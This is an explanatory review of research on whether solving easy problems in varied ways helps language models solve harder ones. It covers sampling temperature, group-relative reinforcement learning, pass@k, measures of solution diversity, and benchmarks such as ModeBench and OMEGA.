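# Does solving easy problems in many ways help a language model solve harder ones? Output diversity, transfer, and reasoning versus memory

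## The question and the ideas it rests on

In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 in at least two ways: 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Suppose one language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) always gives the first solution, while another sometimes gives the first and sometimes the second. Both get full marks, but neither can yet solve puzzles with six numbers. The question is whether the model that gives both solutions is better placed to learn the six-number puzzles.

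Solving easy puzzles in many ways could plausibly help with harder ones, because a six-number puzzle may have no solution that starts the way the one-solution model usually starts, and that model has no other way to begin. But it might not help if six-number puzzles mostly require reliable arithmetic over a longer chain of steps, since a model can learn that by practicing any route, even the same one repeatedly.

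Countdown suits this question because a program can list every valid solution to a puzzle. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses the puzzle above as its illustration and groups the solutions into families by their first number and first operation. Under this coarse grouping, both solutions belong to the same family, "4 ×", so whether two solutions count as different depends on how they are grouped. Competition mathematics is less convenient because its problems have a single correct answer, as *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out, so correct solutions can differ only in the steps that lead to it.

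### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process is called sampling. Because the draws are random, a model given the same puzzle twice can produce two different solutions. Early draws matter most because once the text reads "4 × 7", everything after it has to work from 28.

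Temperature is a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model draws a token. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose that after "4 ×" the model gives "7" a probability of 80% and "9" a probability of 20% at temperature 1. The split becomes 94 to 6 at temperature 0.5 and 67 to 33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the most likely token always wins and repetition is pointless, which is why *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) drew one attempt per question at temperature 0 and 1,024 at each higher temperature.

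Raising the temperature can make a model's output more varied, but it evens out the probabilities at every token, including those where only one choice is right. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested thirteen models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. When the temperature went from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost between 17 and 38 points, and the other seven lost at most 10. On Countdown, Zhou and Li raised the temperature of one trained model from 0.7 to 1.0. The share of all valid solutions found in 64 attempts rose from 11.1% to 12.7%, while accuracy on a single attempt fell from 27.8% to 26.4%. The effect can also differ from question to question, so *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) gives each question its own "temperature profile", the chance of success at each temperature. A comparison of how varied two models are therefore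 means little unless both ran at the same temperature.

### Where a model's solutions come from

Training usually has several stages, and variety can enter or leave at each of them.

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and 9 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.2. Text on that scale contains many worked problems, so a model may solve an easy problem by retrieving something it has stored instead of working it out.

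Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen written solutions. It uses much less data than pretraining. For example, Rahman and colleagues used 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning, about a billion tokens in all, for one SFT run. Whoever assembles the data decides whether to include one solution per problem or several.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts rather than on supplied solutions. An automatic checker tests the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. The reward usually doesn't depend on the method used. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) observe that a correct solution earns the same reward whether the model has produced it a thousand times or never before. A method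 the model already uses often appears in more attempts and so receives more of the reinforcement.

RLVR is usually group-relative. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, 16 of them in *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The algorithm then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes attempts like the successes more likely and attempts like the failures less likely.

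If all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight fail. Only a mixed group, with some of each, teaches anything. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, a group of G attempts is mixed with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

This is close to 1 when p is near one half and falls towards zero at both ends. Unmixed groups are common. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, trained two small Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, drawing problems uniformly and using groups of eight attempts. The share of mixed groups was 45.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 53.4% for the 4-billion one, so roughly half the attempts were in groups from which the model learned nothing.

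### pass@k and coverage

Most of the experiments report their results as pass@k: the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt (p = 0.05), its chance of solving it at least once rises to 56% with 16 attempts and 96% with 64, even though the model has not become more skilled.

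Researchers don't know p exactly, so they sample n attempts and count the c correct ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that using c/n for p in the formula underestimates pass@k on average. The standard correction calculates the probability that k attempts drawn from the n without replacement would all be failures, then subtracts that probability from 1. With 3 correct attempts out of 64, using c/n gives a pass@16 of 54%, while the corrected method gives 58%.

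The formula also connects pass@k to training. The chance that a group of G attempts is mixed is pass@G minus p^G. On a hard problem p^G is negligible, so pass@16 is very nearly the chance that a group of sixteen attempts is mixed and gives the model something to learn from. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.05 on one problem barely changes ordinary accuracy, but it raises that chance from under 2% to 56%.

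Coverage is the share of problems in a set that a model solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts. It can be far higher than single-attempt accuracy. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each.

For any single problem, pass@k depends only on k and p, the chance that one attempt is correct, so it doesn't measure how varied the solutions are. A model that solves the 24 puzzle half the time, always through 28, has the same pass@k at every k as a model that solves it half the time and alternates between 28 and 36. Some of the literature still treats high pass@k as a sign of varied solutions. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) says that pass@k captures the loss of diversity "most cleanly", which cannot be right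 for a single problem.

Zhou and Li give a real example, a word problem from the grade-school set GSM8K. Henry meant to bake twice as many cookies as last year, baked 15 too many, dropped 5 and has 110 left; how many did he bake last year? One can work backwards (110 + 5 = 115, less 15 is 100, half of that is 50) or set up an equation in x. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. After RLVR it did so in none of 64, and 53 of its solutions used the same equation. Its pass@64 was 1 both before and after. RLVR does not always cause this loss. After its own RLVR, a model from the OLMo-3 family solved the problem in all 64 attempts and still worked backwards in at least one.

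Frontier models show the same gap even more starkly. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-colouring problems. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour, and many colourings are valid. All 1,024 of the model's answers were correct, but eight attempts at a problem produced on average 1.16 different colourings.

Matched comparisons of training methods provide similar but weaker evidence. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained two versions of one small model, one with group-relative RLVR and the other by imitation of the model's own shortest correct solutions. At 32 attempts, the two versions scored 96.9% and 97.2%, with no detectable difference, but the RLVR version's correct solutions were 15% less varied. The measure of variety counts distinct three-word sequences, so some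 of that difference may be in phrasing.

Researchers often use pass@k as a measure of diversity, probably because its average over a problem set reflects one kind of spread, which is how widely a model's chance of success extends across problems. Suppose one model solves every problem with probability one half, while another always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have 50% accuracy on a single attempt, but at 16 attempts the first has coverage of almost 100% and the second is still at 50%. Coverage at large k does not, however, measure how many ways a model has of solving any one problem.

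### Three separate claims

Discussions of diversity and reasoning tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One idea is that varied solutions in the training data help. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) provide one of the most direct tests of this in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. From one pool of verified solutions, they picked two SFT sets of equal size, one with solutions as different as possible and one with similar solutions, then applied the same RLVR to both resulting models. On puzzle types that were absent from the SFT data but present in RLVR, the model trained on varied solutions had coverage 16.9 points higher at eight attempts. It also did better on puzzles harder than any in either training stage. The proposed explanation is that varied SFT produces more mixed groups. In a separate pair of models trained on mathematics, 54.7% of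 prompts gave a mixed group after varied SFT, compared with 46.9% after similar SFT. This was measured before RLVR, on a sample of the problems that RLVR would train on. The explanation fits the formula well, but the sample had only 64 prompts, so the difference is 35 prompts versus 30.

A different claim is that keeping variety during RLVR helps. The data stay fixed and the training method changes. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each distinct correct solution the model finds and rehearse them all equally. They report gains in accuracy and variety on three small models. Song and colleagues found that when RLVR narrows a model's answers on problems it has solved, the narrowing spreads to problems it has not solved. Rewarding rarely seen final answers also improved accuracy in their work. Variety in final answers differs from the variety in Countdown's two solutions because,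 on a problem the model has never solved, every distinct answer so far is wrong, so more variety means a wider search.

The remaining claim is that a model which answers in varied ways must be reasoning (deriving the answer from the particulars of the problem) and one which repeats itself must be reciting. A result from Rahman and colleagues counts against this. They used RLVR to train Llama and Qwen models on eight mathematics problems. The Llama model's answers stayed more varied than the Qwen models' answers, yet it mastered the eight problems sooner and improved less on others. By the time its training reward levelled off, it had gained 10.8 points on the test set MATH-500, against 32.1 for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Many of the Llama model's correct answers came after steps that did not support them. Variety predicted improvement only when it was measured among responses whose steps supported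 the answer.

Any of these claims can hold without the others. Varied training data could help just by producing more mixed groups, which wouldn't show whether the model reasons. A model could also recite four memorised solutions, or reason soundly but always in the same way. As usually stated, none of the claims is about harder problems. Better results on more four-number puzzles would count as help, but the question about the two Countdown models involves six-number puzzles.

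### Why solved problems have become a practical concern

As models improve, more of their training problems become saturated, meaning that the model solves them on every sampled attempt. A saturated problem provides no training signal for group-relative RLVR, and the signal fades well before saturation. Ellison and colleagues describe a problem whose success rate climbs from 55% to 92% during training. With groups of eight attempts, 99% of its groups contain both correct and incorrect attempts at the start, but only about 49% do at the end, even though the model still fails one attempt in twelve. *DAPO* recorded a steady rise during training in the share of problems with every attempt correct, and *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) treats the build-up of such problems as a central limitation of the method. Saturation is more extreme at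 the frontier, where seven leading models correctly answered 99.1% of the questions on the first three levels of the benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues.

One response is to discard unmixed groups and keep sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step raised *DAPO*'s score on a competition mathematics test from 42 to 50 points, but in the smaller runs by Ellison and colleagues it raised average accuracy only from 37.7% to 38.5%. Discarding groups requires extra attempts, and it works only while the pool still contains problems of middling difficulty. Writing harder problems with checkable answers is slow. If a model could still learn from saturated problems, through the several ways of solving them or otherwise, a large stock of material would become useful again.

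Some evidence suggests that solving easy problems in many ways can help a language model solve harder ones. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) trained a small Qwen model only on short sums that it already got right on all eight attempts, then tested it on longer ones. Accuracy on the longer sums rose from 10.6% to 14.6% when the model was trained only to imitate correct solutions, and to 22.4% when training also ranked those solutions by quality. On GSM8K the gains were smaller, and accuracy fell from 67.8% to 55.4% in one version where the model judged its own solutions. The ranking that worked best on the sums favoured correct solutions in which the model was most certain of each token, which if anything discourages variety.

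## What counts as solving a problem in a different way

Two correct solutions to the same problem can differ in their wording, final answer, steps or strategy. Studies of output diversity measure all of these, often under the same name, but a result about one kind of diversity may not hold for another.

### Wording, answer, route and strategy

Wording is the most superficial difference between solutions. "There are 3 boxes of 7 pens, so 3 × 7 = 21 pens" and "Each box holds 7 pens, which makes 21 in 3 boxes" contain the same calculation.

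Final answers can differ when a problem has several correct ones. A model asked for a prime number between 20 and 30 can correctly answer 23 or 29.

The route is the sequence of steps. To solve x/2 − 9 = −1, one can add 9 to both sides and then double (x/2 = 8, so x = 16), or double first and then add 18 (x − 18 = −2, so x = 16).

The strategy is the idea that determines which steps to take. An example from Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, is to find the constant term of

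(x² + 2x + 1)(x² − 3x − 2) + (x² + 4x + 3)(x² − 2x − 1)

One strategy is to multiply everything out, collect the terms and read off −5. Another is to use only the constants in the four brackets: 1 × (−2) + 3 × (−1) = −5.

The boundary between a new strategy and a new route is not sharp, but Ju and colleagues had to set one when they instructed a language model to classify solutions. Under their rules, a solution uses a new strategy if it replaces coordinate geometry with vectors, or if it counts the cases to exclude instead of the cases to include. Solving simultaneous equations by substitution instead of elimination does not qualify, nor does proving a result instead of assuming it.

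The claim that varied solutions build transferable skills requires at least variety of route, because a skill is something the model does on the way to an answer. Rewording a solution doesn't change its steps. Different final answers help only if reaching them takes different steps, and checking that 29 is prime takes much the same steps as checking 23. Even different routes may not be enough. The two ways of solving the equation above use nearly the same operations in a different order, so knowing both adds little to what a model can do. Variety of strategy fits the claim better, because a second strategy can work well on harder problems where the first does not. With twenty brackets in each product, for example, multiplying the constants still takes one line, while expanding everything becomes long and error-prone.

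### Measures that compare texts

Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token, and researchers can average it over a whole response. For the earlier 80/20 choice between "7" and "9" after "4 ×", the entropy is 0.72 bits. If the model is equally likely to begin a sentence with "so" or "hence", the entropy is 1 bit, although the choice doesn't affect the mathematics. Token entropy also covers incorrect attempts, as d'Aliberti and colleagues point out, so a model can have high entropy because it can't find a solution.

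Embedding distance compares finished texts. An embedding model converts each text into a vector (a long list of numbers), and texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance is usually 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. But two solutions to the same problem share their subject, notation and numbers even when their methods differ. When Ju and colleagues computed this distance for 8,986 pairs of solutions to 100 problems, the values clustered between 0 and 0.04. The two solutions to the constant-term problem were only 0.015 apart, at the 44th percentile, so by this measure they were slightly more alike than a typical pair.

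In studies of human problem-solving, experts usually compare solutions in pairs, mark each pair as the same or different, and count the distinct solutions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*, had too many solutions for that, so they replaced the experts with two automatic measures, embedding distance and edit distance. Edit distance counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another. It worked well for their maze task, where an answer is a string of moves (r for right, u for up), so a difference in the text is a difference in the route. They used embeddings for mathematics and code. They chose the measure that performed best on each task, which makes the tasks hard to compare and could make the results look somewhat better than they should.

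Li and colleagues then combine the pairwise distances into one score for a set of M solutions. Their main formula uses the eigenvalues of a matrix, but it works out to 1 + (M − 1) × the average distance between two solutions. Very different sets can therefore get the same score. For example, ten solutions score 2.8 if they all differ slightly, with a distance of 0.2 between every two, and also if nine are identical and the tenth is completely different.

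### Reasoning Path Divergence

Ju and colleagues designed Reasoning Path Divergence to respond to strategy more than to wording. First, a language model (Qwen3-14B) summarises each solution in three to five steps, with instructions to describe the method and leave out the particular numbers. An embedding model then converts each step into a vector. For each step in the shorter summary, a program finds the nearest step in the longer one, and the score is the average of these nearest-match distances. If the shorter summary has steps a₁ to aₘ and the longer has steps b₁ to bₙ,

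D = (1/m) × Σᵢ minⱼ distance(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Suppose the shorter summary has three steps and their nearest matches lie at distances 0.05, 0.10 and 0.45. The score is the average, 0.20. The constant-term pair scores 0.259, higher than 87% of pairs, so on this example the method detects a difference that embedding whole texts missed.

A more detailed version of the same solution scores low, as it should, because every step of the short version has a close match in the long one. But if the long solution also contains an original step, the score stays low, because that step never enters the average. The score also doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so the two routes to x = 16 would probably score as nearly identical.

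Another of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to say what the right score would be. The problem asks for the largest a for which ax = x³ + 1 has a real solution. One solution writes a as (x³ + 1)/x and sets the derivative to zero, while the other looks for the point where the line y = ax touches the curve y = x³ + 1. The pair scores higher than 90% of pairs, and Ju and colleagues call the strategies fundamentally different. Yet both solutions use a derivative and both lead to 2x³ = 1, so one could equally call them a single strategy in two presentations. (The problem is also faulty. A cubic equation has a real solution for every a, so there is no largest one.)

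To test Reasoning Path Divergence, Ju and colleagues took 100 problems with at least ten solutions each and had several methods pick the most different pair of solutions to each problem. Qwen3-14B then judged whether the two solutions used different strategies. It judged that they did in 53% of the pairs picked by Reasoning Path Divergence, 48% of those picked using embeddings of whole summaries, 44% of those a language model picked directly, 40% of those picked using embeddings of the full text, and 27% of random pairs. Reasoning Path Divergence did much better than random choice, but it beat summary embeddings by only five problems in a hundred. The same model also wrote the summaries and judged the pairs, although the researchers compared its judgements with those of people.

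The same study measured how much the solutions to each problem varied in strategy. It used problems from OpenThoughts3, a public collection with 16 model-written solutions per problem. After filtering, about 1,600 problems had at least ten complete solutions. For 58% of these, Qwen3-14B classified all the solutions as following one strategy, so sampling many solutions doesn't guarantee many methods.

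These two results cannot use the same standard. If only 42% of problems have two strategies among their solutions, even a perfect method should find a differing pair in only about 42% of cases, not 53%. The gap arises because the model had different instructions: for the 58% figure, it had to look for a choice that changes the whole path of the solution, while for the pairs it had to assume a shared overall strategy and look for differences within it. The 53% therefore includes smaller differences of method, and the success rate under the stricter standard is probably lower.

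### A fingerprint made by fixed rules

Zhang and colleagues needed a measure fast enough for millions of solutions, so they used fixed rules and no language model. A program splits the written reasoning into steps at blank lines, sentence boundaries and linking words. It gives each step a type, such as setup, computation, verification, backtracking or conclusion, according to the first rule that matches. It then records how often each type occurs, which types follow which, where they fall in the solution and how the reasoning branches when one attempt is abandoned for another. These records form a "fingerprint", which has 1,373 numbers for a large set of generated puzzles. The program puts most of the features on a common scale, then measures the difference between two solutions as the ordinary geometric distance between their fingerprints. Choosing training data from about 2.1 million solutions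 this way took about three hours on one machine without a GPU. Selection methods that pass every solution through a large model needed between 64 and 232 GPU-hours.

The fingerprint mostly describes the shape of the reasoning, not its mathematical content. It could represent both solutions to the 24 puzzle as a series of computation steps followed by a conclusion. Checking one solution twice would change its fingerprint but not its method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the distances can reflect wording and do not count distinct algorithms, and they have not yet validated the puzzle version against annotated routes.

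Their own figures support this caution. In one pair of training sets, each with 50,000 puzzle solutions, solutions to the same puzzle were about 2.3 times further apart in the varied set than in the similar one. But the average number of reasoning patterns per puzzle was almost the same, 32 against 31, and the solutions used them equally evenly. The varied set seems to differ more by rearranging familiar patterns than by adding new ones. The version of the measure for OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, comes closer to capturing strategy because it also uses labels such as "modular arithmetic" and "generating functions".

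### Counting solution modes

d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid comparing texts altogether. They use tasks in which a program can check a solution and also assign it to a solution mode, a class of correct solutions that count as the same one. Their measure, pairwise correct-mode diversity (mode diversity for short), is the chance that two randomly chosen correct solutions to a problem belong to different modes. If a mode has a share q of the correct solutions, the chance that both solutions belong to it is q². Adding this up over all modes and subtracting from 1 gives

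mode diversity = 1 − Σ q²

Suppose 90% of a model's correct solutions to the 24 puzzle go through 28 and 10% go through 36. Its mode diversity is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. An even split gives 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.50, the highest possible value for two modes, and m equally common modes give 1 − 1/m. The "effective number" of modes is 1 / (1 − mode diversity), which is 1.22 for the uneven split and 2 for the even one.

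One could instead count the distinct modes in a sample. A mode with share q appears at least once among eight correct solutions with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸. Summing over both modes gives an expected count of 1.57 for the 90/10 split and 1.99 for the even one. If the sample is a fixed number of attempts rather than of correct solutions, however, the count also rises with accuracy. A model that is always right and splits 90/10 produces 1.57 modes in eight attempts on average. A model that is right 20% of the time and splits evenly produces only 1.14, although its correct solutions are more varied. Mode diversity ranks the two correctly because it depends only on how the correct solutions divide between the modes.

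The measure is independent of accuracy, but it needs at least two correct solutions to a problem, so a weak model's average covers only the problems it can solve. The measure also gives little weight to rare modes. A 98/2 split between two modes scores 0.04, almost the same as a single mode, even if a harder problem requires the rare one.

### ModeBench

d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, around this measure. It has five kinds of task, and each has 384 training and 128 test problems at the levels used for training. The counts below are averages for the easiest test problems, and the lists behind them need not contain every valid mode.

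| Domain | Task | Two answers share a mode if | Known modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Fill in missing colours so that no two linked points match | every point has the same colour in both | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine the given numbers to reach a target | the expressions match, ignoring the order of terms in a sum or product | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | the functions return the same four divisors | 229 |
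| MathIR | Choose operations from a menu to solve an equation | the equation goes through the same intermediate forms | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that satisfy nutritional limits | the ingredients are the same | 18.2 |

Only the Countdown and MathIR modes are routes. The equation x/2 − 9 = −1 is a MathIR problem. In the other three domains, a different mode is a different final answer, and finding one may take no new idea. For example, one Python problem uses the numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93. 18 has four divisors other than 1 and itself, and each of the other numbers has two, which already gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes. Models are also told to give only the answer, so ModeBench's checkers cannot detect variety in the reasoning before it.

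Some of the boundaries between modes are debatable. The Countdown checker treats 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 as the same but (3 + 6) + 9 and 3 + (6 + 9) as different. When the researchers repeated part of the analysis with broader modes, most patterns held, but the Python results were sensitive to the change. When they merged each divisor with its partner (2 and 9 for the number 18), one training method's apparent gain of 0.42 modes on Level 3 problems disappeared.

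ModeBench has five difficulty levels. Level 2 increases Countdown from three numbers to four and the graphs from three missing colours to four, and puts x on both sides of the MathIR equations. The researchers adjusted Levels 3, 4 and 5 so that Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively, would be about as accurate on them as a 0.5-billion-parameter model is on Level 1. They did not match mode diversity, and the accuracy match failed for MathIR at Level 4. The definition of a mode is the same at every level, so variety can be compared between easier and harder versions of one task.

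### How varied existing models are

The strongest models tested were accurate, but their solutions varied little. The seven leading models, accessed in September 2026, had 99.1% accuracy on Levels 1 to 3 but a mean mode diversity of only 0.232. Among models with under 2 billion parameters, the most varied reached 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of its prompts correctly.

The small model's score is less impressive than it looks because random guessing also produces variety. A Level 1 graph has three missing colours with three choices for each, so it can be filled in 27 ways, about 6.3 of them valid on average. A random guesser would be right about 23% of the time, and its mode diversity would be at least 0.75 because every test graph has four or more valid colourings.

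The table below gives results for each of the seven models. The first two columns of figures are averages over the combinations of domain and level in which every model had enough correct answers, under stricter formatting rules. The last two columns leave out Python.

| Model | Mode diversity | Effective number of modes | Level 3 problems solved within eight attempts | Distinct modes in eight attempts, Level 3 |
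|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.320 | 1.47 | 99.6% | 1.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.302 | 1.43 | 100% | 1.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 1.36 | 99.4% | 1.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.239 | 1.31 | 100% | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.226 | 1.29 | 99.4% | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.215 | 1.27 | 99.8% | 1.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.142 | 1.17 | 99.8% | 1.35 |

All seven models gave less varied solutions on Level 3 than on Level 1. The problems and some of the prompts also changed between levels, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

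Eight attempts might be too few to show rarer modes, so d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 480 problems, 245,760 in all. On the graph problems, the model found an average of 2.5 colourings per problem at Level 1 and 1.7 at Level 3. On the Python problems, it found 3.8 modes at Level 1 and 1.3 at Level 3, where the average problem has about 355. Its answers varied most on PantryPlan, where it found between 4.9 and 6.9 of the 16 or 17 known sets of ingredients. Doubling the sample from 256 to 512 responses added 0.6 to 0.7 modes in PantryPlan but almost nothing in Python or MathIR at the two higher levels.

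On MathIR, which matters most for the question of routes, GPT-5.6 Sol found 1.9 routes per problem at Level 1 and about one at Levels 2 and 3, though each problem had at least five. This narrowness came partly from the prompt, which included guidance on the order of operations. Removing the guidance on 16 problems at each level raised the expected number of routes in eight correct answers by about 0.87 at both Level 2 and Level 3, so the model could evidently use routes that it wasn't using with the guidance.

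Other settings had less consistent effects. When five of the models ran without explicit reasoning (the working that a model writes before its answer), all five solved fewer problems. Mode diversity rose from 0.154 to 0.364 for Grok 4.3 but fell from 0.226 to 0.145 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With reasoning off, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's temperature from 0 to 2 increased the number of modes in eight attempts from 0.67 to 1.15, while accuracy on a single attempt fell from 62.1% to 55.9%. Raising Kimi K3's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, mostly because responses ran on until they reached the length limit.

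Combining models was more reliable. For all 21 possible pairs, four answers from each model gave more distinct modes than the average for eight answers from either model alone. The gain was modest, 0.12 to 0.27 modes per problem, but it shows that the models do not all produce the same solutions.

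## What makes a problem harder, and what carries over from easier ones

What carries over from easy problems to harder ones depends on what makes the harder ones difficult. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three operations and a six-number puzzle takes five, but the number of possible expressions rises from 7,680 to about 31 million, counting every arrangement of numbers, operations and brackets. Practice on four-number puzzles could make a model's arithmetic reliable enough for the two extra steps without teaching it to find a solution among 4,000 times as many expressions.

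### Kinds of difficulty

Many studies define a problem's difficulty by how hard it is for people. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used six measures of this kind for school, college and trivia questions: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required (from recall up to evaluation), question length, answer length, and the number of steps in a human solution. A seventh measure was based on how hard a question was for smaller models to learn. The measures were only weakly correlated, but model accuracy fell as difficulty rose on each.

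Difficulty for a particular model is simpler to define, as the model's solve rate, the share of its sampled attempts that succeed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems into bands by the number of attempts until the first success. A problem is "Easy" if the model solves it on the first attempt, "Medium" if it does so by the 8th, "Hard" by the 32nd, "Frontier" by the 256th, and "Beyond" if all 256 attempts fail.

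The questions that are hard for models can be quite different from those that are hard for people. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how thousands of models had answered them. A third-grade science question about what happens to a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is moving was in the hardest tenth, while an eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do was in the easiest tenth. The number of steps in the written solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on a set of competition problems.

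A model can fail a problem for at least three reasons, and its solve rate doesn't distinguish between them. The problem may need more steps of a kind the model already knows, as when a model that learned to add 10-digit numbers has to add 100-digit ones. It may need a new combination of known skills, or an idea outside the model's usual methods.

Practice on easier problems should help with harder ones that differ only in having more steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves 90% of five-step problems and 36% of fifty-step ones. If practice on five-step problems raises the rate to 99% per step, accuracy on those problems improves by only 5 points, but accuracy on fifty-step problems improves by 24, to about 60%. This improvement is possible even if the model learns only one way to solve each problem. The calculation doesn't apply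 to problems that need a step the model never takes.

### OMEGA: longer problems, new combinations and new ideas

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a mathematics benchmark that tests these three reasons separately. A program generates the problems and computes their answers, using 40 templates in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. Each template has levels of complexity, set by features such as the number of sides of a polygon or the size of a matrix. The benchmark pairs training problems with test problems in three ways.

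| Split | Example of training | Example of test | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an 8-sided polygon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon | More of the same work |
| Compositional | Find the highest common factor of two integers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the highest common factor of two polynomials | Two skills that have to work together |
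| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can form | Count the n-letter words when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters | A different strategy |

In the compositional example, the polynomials are x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. They factorise as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is the common factor, x² + 1. The solver has to see that the idea of a common factor applies to polynomials too.

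In the transformative example, the training problem can be solved by casework: 40 words have three c's, 60 have two and 30 have one, which makes 130. Casework also works on the test problem, but with n = 10 there are 63 combinations of letter counts to add up. The new idea that makes it easier is to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times. For n = 10 this gives 59,049 − 3 = 59,046.

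For each pairing, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems with group-relative RLVR. In the exploratory split, they trained on levels 1 and 2 and tested on higher levels. Dziri (2025), summarising *OMEGA* for the research institute Ai2, puts the average gain at 38 points on the trained levels and 19 on moderately harder ones. The best results were on logic-grid puzzles, where accuracy rose from 30% to 91% on the trained levels and reached 83% on harder ones. Geometry gained 31 points on the trained levels and 8 on harder ones. The gains disappeared at the hardest levels. On highest common factors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% whether training covered levels 1 and 2 or levels 1 to 4.

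In the compositional split, RLVR improved the separate skills much more than the combinations. Accuracy on one skill, rotating polygons, rose from 13% to 69%, but accuracy on problems that combined two skills typically rose by less than 6 points. These small gains are weaker evidence against transfer than they seem, because the model remained poor at some of the separate skills. Its accuracy on pattern matching, for example, rose only from 6% to 16%, and a model can hardly combine a skill it lacks. In follow-up tests, accuracy on the combined problems rose by 7.5 to 15 points for some pairs of closely related skills, and replacing one of the skills with a less related one removed most or all of the gain.

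The transformative split showed almost no transfer. Accuracy on the test problems was often 0% after training. One setting gained 10 points, but the model's written solutions showed that it was still using the familiar method, on test problems simple enough for that method to work. On matrix rank, training raised accuracy on the familiar problems by 56 points but lowered accuracy on the problems needing another approach by 30 points, from 70%. Practising one method seems to have displaced whatever the model had been doing to solve those problems.

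That last result is the most suggestive for the question of variety, but it comes from one setting and one small model. More generally, these runs show what 1,000 problems of one type did for a 7-billion-parameter model in 2025, and we can't conclude from them whether language models can find new ideas at all.

### Training on easy data instead of hard data

The early studies had a practical motive. Labelling hard problems correctly is slow and expensive, so researchers wanted to know how much of the benefit of hard training data they could get from easy data. Hase and colleagues measured this with a ratio they call the supervision gap recovered:

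(accuracy after easy data − accuracy with no training data) / (accuracy after hard data − accuracy with no training data)

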